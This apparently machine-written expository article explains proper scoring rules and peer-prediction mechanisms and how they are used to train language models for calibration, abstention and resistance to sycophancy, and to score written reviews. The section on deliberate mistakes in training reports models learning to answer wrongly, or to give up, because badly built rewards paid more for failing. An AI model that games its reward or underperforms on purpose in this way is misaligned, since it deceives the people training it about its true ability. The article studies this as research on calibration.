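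Shared training also weakens the truth serum. If four models all believe in the apple and all forecast that the others will say "apple", the answer is exactly as common as forecast, so its information score is 0. No better-informed minority is present to expose the mistake. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum as a training reward, notes a related limit from Prelec's original paper. When everyone already knows how common each answer is, the difference in reward between an honest and a deceptive answer shrinks toward zero. Models trained on much the same text may be close to that situation.

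Mixing dissimilar models reduces the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and open ones, and adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. In *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), three models chosen because they reasoned differently on practice tasks predicted events better than a vote of all 25 candidates. But a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. On Hossain and colleagues' preference test, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three frontier judges from different companies.

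Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a panel's agreement. A peer-prediction scheme for models would need such a set for the same reason the restaurant website needed a trusted reviewer.

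## Training experiments: the score as the training reward

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it answers many questions, a program or another model grades the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can use scoring rules in both stages.

Pretraining already applies the logarithmic rule to the next token. This doesn't make a model's stated confidence honest, because the rule scores only the model's forecast of what a writer wrote next. Suppose a training text reads "I'm 90% sure the bridge opened in 1932." The rule rewards the model for giving "90%" a high probability, regardless of when the bridge opened. If people who write "90% sure" are right 70% of the time, a model that predicts their text perfectly will reproduce their overconfidence.

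Later training often adds to the problem. For questions with known answers, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never lowers the reward and stated confidence doesn't affect it. Moon found that another common stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, made four families of open models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The gap between the probability they gave their chosen option and their accuracy grew by nine percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

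### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

If a model picks an answer and states its confidence, using the quadratic rule as the only reward can favor deliberate mistakes. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 loses nothing, while an honest report of 0.7 loses 0.21 on average.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the reward for correctness and add the quadratic term to it. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

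c − (q − c)².

An answer with probability p of being right, reported with confidence q, then earns p² − (q − p)² on average. Honest confidence (q = p) is still the best report, and it earns p². An honestly reported answer therefore earns 0.49 on average if it has a 70% chance of being right, 0.16 if it has a 40% chance, and 0 if it is a deliberate mistake, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more.

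Damani and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, 32 in this case, and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. They trained one model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They trained another model on 15,000 math problems. The models had to reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with the answer, and then state their confidence in it.

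The table shows results on the same kind of question as in training, with calibration error in percentage points. The classifier is a second model of the same size that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Math accuracy | Math calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 53 | 56.1% | 39 |
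| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 72.9% | 26 |
| Correctness reward, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 72.9% | 10 |
| Correctness and quadratic reward | 62.1% | 3 | 72.7% | 10 |

The quadratic term lowered accuracy by less than one point and removed most of the calibration error. The classifier did nearly as well but doubled the number of models to run.

A model that always reported 62% confidence on HotpotQA would also have had almost no calibration error, and its average quadratic deduction would have been 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24. The trained model's deduction was 0.21, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly.

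The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to discuss its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. When they told the model trained with the quadratic term to skip this discussion, its error rose from 3 to 9 points.

### Deliberate mistakes in training

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that models learn to answer wrongly when doing so earns a higher reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. The table shows the model's accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

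| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + quadratic | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × quadratic | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Quadratic only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the quadratic term changes the average reward for an honest report to 2p² − p, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so a deliberate mistake gets a higher reward on those questions. With the logarithmic rule, the same happens when p is below about 0.65. The share of correct answers lost was largest on the hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

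Doubling the quadratic term barely changed accuracy on one set of math problems. On another, it reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy problems, about half of which the model could solve when rewarded only for correctness. The reward can't fully explain this drop, because a proper attempt still earned a higher reward wherever the model had a good chance of being right. Training may have taught the model to give up on every problem.

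Tan and colleagues prove that a proper reward removes the temptation if, at zero stated confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The reward of Damani and colleagues just meets this condition, since both answers earn 0. The logarithmic rule fails it, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. Setting a minimum confidence above 0 and scaling down the logarithmic term to match fixes this.

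Schervish's mixture of bets also explains why the safe reward works. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model states a confidence q, and its reward is averaged over many thresholds. At each threshold t, the answer is released only if q is at least t. Suppose a released answer earns 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong, an unreleased one earns 0, and all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally. The average is then q − q²/2 for a correct answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the reward of Damani and colleagues. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward from a released answer is never negative. An answer that is more likely to be right has a higher expected reward at each threshold it meets, and it meets more thresholds.

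### Training a model to follow a requested threshold

A model can learn to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold in the prompt, instead of reporting a confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination* first tried to train this directly. Its training prompts contained a random threshold t, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeded t. The model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold.

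He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reproduced this failure and traced it to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses abstain and the other four are wrong. The wrong ones lose 1 point each at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. After the division, the abstentions score +1 and the wrong answers −1 in both cases, so the higher penalty has no effect. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of the difference, and these were rare.

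He and colleagues therefore removed the division. This let the large penalties at high thresholds dominate training, so they multiplied the rewards at each threshold t by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. The multiplication doesn't change which questions are worth answering. They trained open models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 math and HotpotQA questions, with thresholds between 0 and 0.9.

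As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, short of the 90% requested. On difficult competition math, abstention rose fairly smoothly as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, including between 0.90 and 0.95, a range the training did not cover.

He and colleagues also compared their method with one that asks the model for a confidence, as Damani and colleagues do, and has a program apply the threshold. On a scale where always abstaining scores 0, the larger model scored 0.261 when it decided for itself whether to answer and 0.236 with the program. The smaller model scored 0.214 on its own and 0.235 with the program. Neither approach is clearly better, but a stated confidence also shows the user how sure the model is.

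*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) had found that models each trained for one fixed penalty beat a single model trained to adjust to different penalties. He and colleagues' success suggests that one model can learn to adjust, but the result depends on details of the training. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions without dividing by the standard deviation. The reward was 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which amounts to fixing b at 1. Their model failed to distinguish the thresholds, as did He and colleagues' model when b was fixed at 1.

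When the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of trivia questions that Terven and colleagues' model answered fell by 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a control model that saw the same prompts but whose reward always used a threshold of 0.75. One reason the first model didn't respond more than the control is that if all the responses in a group are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. The training run was also short, and the results varied widely between three repetitions.

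Terven and colleagues got a clearer gain when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it with the logarithmic rule to judge whether answers were right. They released only answers whose estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. This system answered 30.9% of the trivia questions, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. With the original model's recalibrated confidence instead, the system answered only 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

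### Confidence along a multi-step task

An agent that works through a task in many steps could report its chance of success after each one. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score for such reports:

TPS = Σ_t w_t S(F_t, Y).

Here F_t is the probability of eventual success reported at step t, Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, S is a strictly proper scoring rule, and the weights w_t are positive and fixed in advance. Each report has its own term, so the agent maximizes the expected total only by reporting honestly at every step. An honest agent's reports can fall after a mistake and recover later.

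Scoring only the average of the reports would lose this property. Suppose an agent believes 0.5 at the first step and 0.8 at the second. Honest reports average 0.65, but the best single forecast is now 0.8. Reporting 1 at the second step raises the average to 0.75 and lowers the agent's expected quadratic deduction from 0.1825 to 0.1625.

Some tasks hit a step limit before they succeed or fail. The exact version of the score then requires the probability that the agent would have succeeded if it had continued. Raghu and colleagues' simpler version counts unfinished tasks as failures, which rewards the agent for forecasting whether it will succeed within the limit.

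The score was tested on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. In 201 tasks from Tau2-Bench, which tests agents in conversations with users, the model's stated confidence was nearly always 90%, 95% or 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, this scored 5.66 points worse than always stating the average success rate. After recalibration, it scored only 0.008 points better than that constant forecast, so the model's confidence contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed.

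Raghu and colleagues use the score only to evaluate agents. If it were the only training reward, an agent could score well by forecasting failure and then failing deliberately. Under the quadratic rule, adding a bonus of 1 for success would prevent this if the weights add up to 1. Turning a failure into a success changes the deduction at each step by 1 − 2F_t, which is at most 1, so the total deduction never rises by more than the bonus.

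### The truth serum as a reward against sycophancy

All these rewards need ground truth. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* replaces it with the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The method needs only the model in training, whereas Qiu and colleagues' scheme uses weaker models to score the reports. Each prompt contains a true/false question and a user's opinion about it. GRPO samples 64 responses, which act as the serum's respondents. Each gives an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would say "true". Its reward is its information score plus its prediction score, calculated from all 64 answers and forecasts.

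The theory treats each response as a respondent with a private signal, drawn at random from the answers the model would give honestly. It assumes that all responses share a prior, that each signal is evidence about the others, and that a sycophantic response repeats the user's view whatever its signal. The three theorems are:

- An honest forecast earns the most.
- In a large enough group, repeating the user's view earns less on average than answering honestly, even if some of the other responses are sycophantic.
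- If all responses use the same rule to turn signals into answers, no rule earns a higher information score than honesty. Always giving the opposite answer earns the same.

These theorems compare average rewards and don't prove that training reduces sycophancy. They also idealize the private signals, because all 64 responses come from the same weights and prompt and differ only through random sampling. "Honest" here means the answer the model would give without the user's influence, so the reward could preserve a mistaken belief.

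If all 64 responses give the same answer and forecast it with certainty, they score 0, as colluding diners do. GRPO then has no score differences to learn from, so the model stays there. Before the responses become unanimous, though, those giving the majority answer can score above 0. Suppose 90% of the responses repeat the user's view while every forecast says 60%. The majority then scores ln(0.9/0.6) − 0.23 = 0.18, and the dissenters score ln(0.1/0.4) − 0.23 = −1.61. Training will favor the majority answer until the forecasts match its actual share. Two of the runs collapsed to a single answer in this way, and one of them used only the information score as the reward.

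After training with the full reward, SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, changed its answer under pressure on 4% of 100 test questions, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training it on correct answers reduced the rate of changed answers to 5%, so the serum did about as well without ground truth. Supervised training on synthetic examples with correct answers reduced that rate to 1% with about an eightieth of the computing.

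Other results make it less clear why the serum worked. Rewarding only the forecasts reduced sycophancy by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward, although the forecast score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. The robust truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes didn't reduce sycophancy. A simpler scheme with weaker guarantees, which gives a larger reward for agreement on rarer answers, reduced it by 15 points. On the same test, the full reward had almost no effect on Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of similar size, though some of them were less sycophantic to begin with. Each experiment was a single run, so chance may explain some of these differences.

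### Tasks unlike the training data

Damani and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of questions, including trivia, graduate-level science and common sense. The columns in this table show what the models trained on.

| Model | Accuracy after HotpotQA | Calibration error after HotpotQA | Accuracy after math | Calibration error after math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 53.3% | 40 | 47.8% | 45 |
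| Correctness reward | 53.9% | 46 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Correctness reward, plus a classifier | 53.9% | 24 | 52.5% | 33 |
| Correctness and quadratic reward | 56.2% | 21 | 50.9% | 25 |

Training for correctness alone made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse than in the pretrained model. The quadratic reward roughly halved the error on these questions, so the model had learned something about its own reliability that carried over to them. But the remaining error of 21 to 25 points is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right. On HotpotQA the total was usually close to 100%.

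The threshold-trained models of He and colleagues struggled most with obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the larger model was right 8.3% of the time when it had to answer everything. Its average shortfall from the requested accuracy implies that only about 9% of its answers were right across the thresholds above 0, so choosing which questions to answer barely improved its accuracy. Terven and colleagues' separate judge, which learned from trivia questions, also lost its advantage over always abstaining when tested on a second set of factual questions. It scored slightly worse than always abstaining there, but still better than the original model's confidence.

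The truth-serum model's improvement carried over to a different prompt. The model was trained with a prompt that asked for a forecast, but the drop from 23% to 4% was measured with a plain prompt that asked only for an answer.

Moon's fine-tuned model was much more sensitive to wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on example responses that followed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not been trained on. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% at 0.75.

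## Tests on archived reviews: a language model as the predictor

The restaurant website could turn one diner's report into a probability for another's because there were only two possible reports. This is much harder with written reviews, which have no fixed list of judgments. Even if each review contained only ten yes/no judgments, there would be 1,024 possible reviews and more than a million pairs, far too many to tabulate from past reviews.

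In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Xu and colleagues get the probability from a language model instead. A language model can assign a probability to any text that might follow another, so it can estimate how likely one review is given another. They suggest that free text may even be easier to handle than ratings because it gives the model more information. Their scheme needs no trusted reference review, whereas *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) compares students' reviews with an instructor's.

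### Scoring one review by another

In the generative peer prediction mechanism, the predictor reads reviewer i's review xᵢ and estimates the probability of the review xⱼ that someone else wrote about the same paper or restaurant. Reviewer i earns

score = log Pr_LLM(xⱼ | xᵢ).

This is the scheme of Miller and colleagues, with a language model in place of the known probabilities.

Suppose Ann and Ben review a paper about a new algorithm, and Ben's only comment is that the experiments are too narrow. Without seeing Ann's review, the predictor gives this complaint a probability of 0.1. If Ann writes that the algorithm was tried on a single dataset, the probability might rise to 0.4, which raises her score from ln 0.1 = −2.30 to ln 0.4 = −0.92.

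Ann could have taken that remark from the abstract. The generative synopsis peer prediction mechanism therefore also shows the predictor a synopsis θ, such as the abstract:

score = log Pr_LLM(xⱼ | xᵢ, θ).

If the abstract mentions the single dataset, the predictor might already give Ben's complaint a probability of 0.38, so Ann's remark raises her score only from −0.97 to −0.92. If Ann and Ben had both found an error in a proof, the abstract would not have revealed it, and Ann would still earn the full reward for pointing it out.

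### What the guarantee requires

Lu and colleagues' theory has three levels of effort. A reviewer who reads carefully observes a detailed signal Xᵢ, one who skims observes only a part of it, Lᵢ, and one who makes no effort observes nothing. The theory assumes that the other reviewer reads carefully and reports honestly. It also assumes that, whatever Ann's signal is, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of Ben's review and the predictor's is at most ε.

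The proof compares expected scores. An honest, careful reader expects at least −H(Xⱼ | Xᵢ) − ε, where H is the entropy, or the uncertainty that remains about the other review. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, someone who skims can't expect more than −H(Xⱼ | Lᵢ), which is what a perfect forecast from their own information would earn. Subtracting gives

gain from careful reading over skimming ≥ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Lᵢ) − ε,

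where I is the mutual information, here the amount that careful reading reveals about the other review beyond what skimming reveals. The gain over making no effort is at least I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ) − ε. Someone who reads carefully and then misreports gains less than ε.

Scaling up the scores to cover the cost of careful reading also scales up the error. If careful reading costs a reviewer $50 more than skimming and reveals 2 units of information, each unit of score must pay $25, and an error of 0.4 could then let the reviewer gain up to $10 by deviating. A synopsis that contains everything a skimmer would learn lowers the guaranteed gain of skimming over making no effort, but not that of careful reading over skimming.

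The accuracy assumption is hard to meet for long texts. The divergence for a whole review is the sum of the predictor's expected errors on each token. An average error of 0.1 per token therefore adds up to 20 over 200 tokens, which is larger than most of the score differences Lu and colleagues measured between good and bad reviews. Errors that affect both kinds of review equally cancel out, so the scheme may still work, but the theorem alone can't guarantee it. Nobody can measure ε directly, because the true probabilities of reviews are unknown.

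Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, checked whether a predictor's probabilities are consistent with each other. For true probabilities, Pr(x) × Pr(y | x) equals Pr(y) × Pr(x | y). They ranked 5,328 pairs of reviews by each product, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. This is weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because both products are low for long reviews, so length alone could produce much of the correlation.

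For their own scheme, Qiu and colleagues instead let the answering and predicting models start from different beliefs, as long as each model draws its beliefs independently from the same distribution. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium if there are enough models of both kinds. Halving the gain from lying that the designer will tolerate slightly more than doubles the number required. The independence assumption fits models poorly when they have learned from much of the same text.

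### Turning a review into a number

If the predictor is an open model, Lu and colleagues can read its token probabilities directly. They show it Ann's review, force it to write Ben's review token by token, and add up the logarithms:

log Pr_LLM(xⱼ | xᵢ) = Σₖ log Pr_LLM(token k of xⱼ | xᵢ, earlier tokens of xⱼ).

The model only supplies probabilities for the words and chooses none of them. Lu and colleagues used Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

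Two reviews of the same paper resemble each other in ways that deserve no reward. For example, most reviewers begin by summarizing the paper. Lu and colleagues therefore have GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 rewrite each review as a list of short judgments that begin with phrases such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes". This removes personal style and summaries, but it may also remove some of the insight, because the instructions tell the model to leave out specific details about methods and findings.

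When a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, a model rates how strongly Ann's review supports each of Ben's judgments, from −3 for a strong contradiction to 3 for strong support. Each point roughly doubles the probability of the judgment, so a rating of 2 means Ann's review makes it about four times as likely. Ann's score is the sum of the ratings. This method ignores judgments that Ben didn't make, so Ann might score well by listing every common complaint and compliment.

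Lu and colleagues also tried a method closer to the old tables. They sorted judgments into 30 clusters and counted how often each appeared in both reviews of a pair. This worked much worse for research papers, probably because the clusters discard most of the detail.

### Replaced and halved reviews

The tests used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, and 198,444 reviews of 1,000 restaurants on Yelp. Lu and colleagues drew pairs of reviews of the same item, 500 from ICLR and 1,000 from Yelp. They scored the first review in each pair against the second, then replaced the first with a worse version and scored that against the same second review.

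The table shows the average fall in the score from token probabilities, with the reviews rewritten and no synopsis. The last two columns show the number of comparisons, (2 × standard deviation / average fall)², at which the average fall reaches twice its standard error.

| Change to the review | ICLR: fall (standard deviation) | Yelp: fall (standard deviation) | Comparisons needed, ICLR | Comparisons needed, Yelp |
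|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a review of another item | 20.8 (20.5) | 5.0 (10.9) | 4 | 19 |
| Every other sentence deleted | 5.1 (15.3) | 0.5 (7.3) | 36 | 870 |
| Every other judgment deleted | 8.9 (10.5) | 0.4 (5.6) | 6 | 790 |

All the changes lowered the average score. A scheme that used only the reviewers' numerical ratings also detected reviews of the wrong item, but it needed about 35 comparisons for ICLR and 470 for Yelp, so the text contains information that the ratings don't.

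Halving a restaurant review barely lowered its score on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because Yelp reviews are shorter and more varied, which makes them harder to predict. Diners would therefore have little incentive to write more, which is a serious weakness for the kind of website that peer prediction was designed for.

The quality of the predictor also matters. When Llama 2 replaced GPT-4 as the model that rates judgments from −3 to 3, ICLR reviews cut in half scored slightly higher than complete ones.

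### Reviews written by a model

Lu and colleagues then replaced human ICLR reviews with reviews that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote after reading the paper. They chose the 2020 conference because its reviewers are unlikely to have used language models. The table shows the fall in score, with standard deviations in brackets.

| How the predictor saw the reviews | GPT-3.5 review | GPT-4 review |
|---|---|---|
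| Rewritten, without the abstract | 10.0 (19.3) | 2.9 (20.5) |
| Rewritten, with the abstract | 9.2 (14.2) | 5.4 (14.7) |
| Original wording, without the abstract | 8.1 (31.9) | −0.5 (31.7) |
| Original wording, with the abstract | 13.8 (23.7) | 12.9 (23.6) |

With rewriting, human reviews scored highest and GPT-3.5's lowest, as Lu and colleagues expected. Without rewriting or the abstract, GPT-4's reviews scored about as well as human ones.

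The version that used the original wording with the abstract was best at separating human reviews from GPT-4's, but it gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly the same score. Lu and colleagues suspect that the predictor was responding to writing style, which the two models share. If so, this version partly rewards people for sounding human, and a cheater could defeat it by asking a model to imitate a person's style.

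### Paying one reviewer

A conference might want to know whether a particular reviewer submits GPT-4's text. The gap between human and GPT-4 reviews reaches twice its standard error after about 200 reviews without the abstract, or about 30 with it. Someone who writes five reviews a year would need 40 years to write 200 and six years to write 30.

Even these figures are optimistic. They come from comparing two reviews of the same paper against the same third review, which removes much of the noise. An organizer could make a similar comparison by generating a GPT-4 review of every paper. Otherwise, a reviewer's average score also depends on how predictable the other reviews are. A long review has a low probability whatever Ann writes, so she would score worse if Ben wrote a long one.

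The organizer doesn't have to identify cheaters for the incentives to work, because a risk-neutral reviewer responds only to the average payment. But the payments would be very noisy. Suppose an honest review takes $100 worth of time and a GPT-4 review takes none. With the abstract, the organizer would have to pay about $19 per point of score to make honesty worthwhile. The difference between the payments for the two reviews would then have a standard deviation of about $270, and the GPT-4 review would earn more than the honest one about 36% of the time. Without the abstract, the standard deviation would be about $700, and the GPT-4 review would earn more about 44% of the time.

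Organizers often want a ranking as well as text. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, point out that existing peer-prediction methods don't give people a reason to turn a detailed opinion into a ranking honestly. Their mechanism pays a reviewer according to Kendall's tau between the reviewer's ranking and that of one randomly chosen peer. Tau is the share of pairs of papers that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If Ann ranks three papers A, B, C and Ben ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The incentive also works for risk-averse reviewers, who might misreport if they received noisy payments based on the logarithmic rule.

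The reviewers in these archives weren't paid by any of the mechanisms and didn't know about them. The tests show which texts the formulas score higher, but not whether people would work harder or look for ways to exploit the formulas. The replacements are also crude. A lazy reviewer is more likely to write a few vague paragraphs than to delete every other sentence of a careful review, so GPT-4's reviews are the most realistic test. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study more sophisticated manipulation.

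### Stock text that reviewers share

Two reviewers could exploit the mechanism by submitting the same stock text. Language models readily repeat text they have just read, so a predictor that sees Ann's text may give Ben's identical text a very high probability. A perfect prediction scores 0, the maximum, while two honest reviews that differ score far below that. The predictor is instructed to provide its own judgments, which may weaken this effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

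Xu and colleagues subtract the probability that the predictor gave the review before it saw the other one:

score = log Pr_LLM(y | x) − log Pr_LLM(y).

Here x is the review being scored and y is the other review. On average, the score estimates the mutual information between the two. It doesn't penalize Ann for the length of Ben's review, but it can reward stock text. If everyone always submitted the same text, the true mutual information would be 0. But the predictor's initial probabilities don't reflect that everyone uses the text, so it gives the text a low probability on its own and a high one given a copy, which makes the score large. Correlated agreement wouldn't reward such text, but Lu and colleagues leave combining it with their mechanism to future work.

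Xu and colleagues did test simpler manipulations. Rephrasing reviews with a language model or padding them with fixed, meaningless sentences didn't raise the scores. These tests changed only one of the two reviews, so they don't cover the case where both reviewers use the same padding. The result also depended on which model rewrote the reviews before scoring. When Llama 3.2 90B did this instead of GPT-4o, padding raised the scores by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, and rephrasing with Llama 3.1 raised them by 0.12 to 0.16.

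They also compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43, or 0.48 when the predictor was also given a short abstract of each proposal. It fell from 0.43 to 0.27 when Llama rewrote the reviews. The scores are therefore somewhat related to a person's judgment of quality, but they would often rank two students in the wrong order.

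### Newer models and human reviewers

In the 2024 tests, human reviews outscored GPT-4's. Xu and colleagues later had 20 models review 300 papers from ICLR 2023, and several of the larger ones scored higher than the average human reviewer, even when the predictor saw the abstract. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of all the models.

Human reviewers scored highest only when the predictor also saw a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models took these points from the papers, while reviewers often don't bother to repeat what the authors have already said. Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 11.5 to 5.9 when the predictor saw the summary, so about half of what it had contributed beyond the abstract was already in the authors' statements.

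A synopsis therefore has to become more detailed as models improve, and this may not work indefinitely. The models in these tests are far weaker than those of late 2026, which may find flaws that a paper's authors didn't mention and that human reviewers would also notice. Reviews that point out such flaws would deserve a high score for their content, but the mechanism would then no longer give people a reason to write their own.

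Models also write some of the reviews used for comparison. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a study of collusion between reviewers, cites estimates that 15% to 21% of reviews at recent top conferences show signs of help from a language model. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted GPT-4o's text, their method might give GPT-4o the highest score for matching its own text.

### Workers who copy a model's answers

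If a restaurant website that uses correlated agreement knows that some diners rate by the alphabet, it can take both restaurants in each comparison from the same half of the alphabet. Those diners then agree about different restaurants as often as about the same one, so they earn 0 instead of 0.5. Honest diners still earn 0.18.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) use this idea to catch paid data labelers who copy a language model's answers, in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The requester asks a model to label the same items, then compares workers only within each group of items that the model labeled alike.

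A model's answers vary, so the website's copy doesn't always give the same answers as the diners' copies. Suppose a model leans toward "high" for half of the restaurants and "low" for the rest, regardless of the food, and gives the answer it leans toward 90% of the time. Two diners who copy it agree about the same restaurant 82% of the time and about different ones 50% of the time, so ordinary correlated agreement pays them the difference, 0.32. When the website compares only restaurants that received the same label from its own copy of the model, the copiers agree about different restaurants 70% of the time, so they earn about 0.12, which is less than honest diners earn.

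This is enough to discourage workers who sometimes copy or guess instead of judging the item themselves. It requires that, after accounting for the requester's model, two people's honest answers share more information than two copied answers do, or than one copied and one honest answer do. Preventing workers from combining their own judgment with the model's in more elaborate ways requires a much stronger condition. The copied answers must be nearly independent of each other and of the truth, again after accounting for the requester's model.

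Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on 3,459 social media comments, which workers had labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers. They generated labels with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. The stronger condition generally failed, but the weaker one generally held when the requester and the copiers used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons, where two copies of the model scored 0.256 even after the adjustment, compared with 0.225 for two human workers. Two people who copied GPT-4 on this task could therefore have earned more than two honest workers.

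To test whether the scores could be used to identify cheaters, Zhang and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated workers who copied GPT-4. They replaced others with simulated workers who guessed or nearly always gave the most common label. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater.

| Labeling task | Ordinary correlated agreement | Adjusted for the model's labels |
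|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made little difference on the first three tasks but a large one on the chatbot comparisons. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds for that task, the ordinary scheme's figure was 0.43 or lower, which is worse than chance, while the adjusted scheme's was 0.77 or lower. Even when the requester labeled only half of the items, the adjusted scheme beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly every case. If the requester doesn't know which model the workers use, it can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest.

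Zhang and colleagues also sketch a version for written reviews. GPT-4 turns each review into a vector of 19 numbers that describe its attitude to different aspects of a paper. The method then removes the part of each vector that points in the same direction as the vector for a model-written review, and compares what remains for the two reviewers. The theory doesn't cover this version, and they leave large-scale tests to future work.

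All of this assumes that people judge better than models. If models are much more accurate, the information two people share beyond the model's answer may be a mistake they both make. For example, when a model correctly answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the adjusted scheme could reward two workers for both answering Sydney.

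## Tests of language models as scorers of text and of other models

A teacher who has marked a piece of homework can check a student's review of it against their own review, without peer prediction. The teacher still has to convert the two written reviews into a form that a proper scoring rule can compare, and a language model can do that. Researchers have also given models larger roles, such as determining every participant's payment or scoring the answers of much stronger models.

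### Turning a review into answers that a rule can score

*Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses the language model only to read text. GPT-4 lists the points raised in an instructor's reviews of several submissions for the same homework problem, such as whether a proof by induction covers the base case, and marks whether each review agrees with each point. These marks show how common each mistake is. GPT-4 then reads a student's review of one submission and marks it as agreeing, disagreeing or silent on each point. A proper scoring rule compares these marks with those for the instructor's review of that submission.

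Suppose one submission in five lacks the base case. For this point, the student earns the following.

| Student's review | Instructor finds the base case | Instructor finds it missing |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is there | 0.625 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Says it is missing | 0.375 | 1 |

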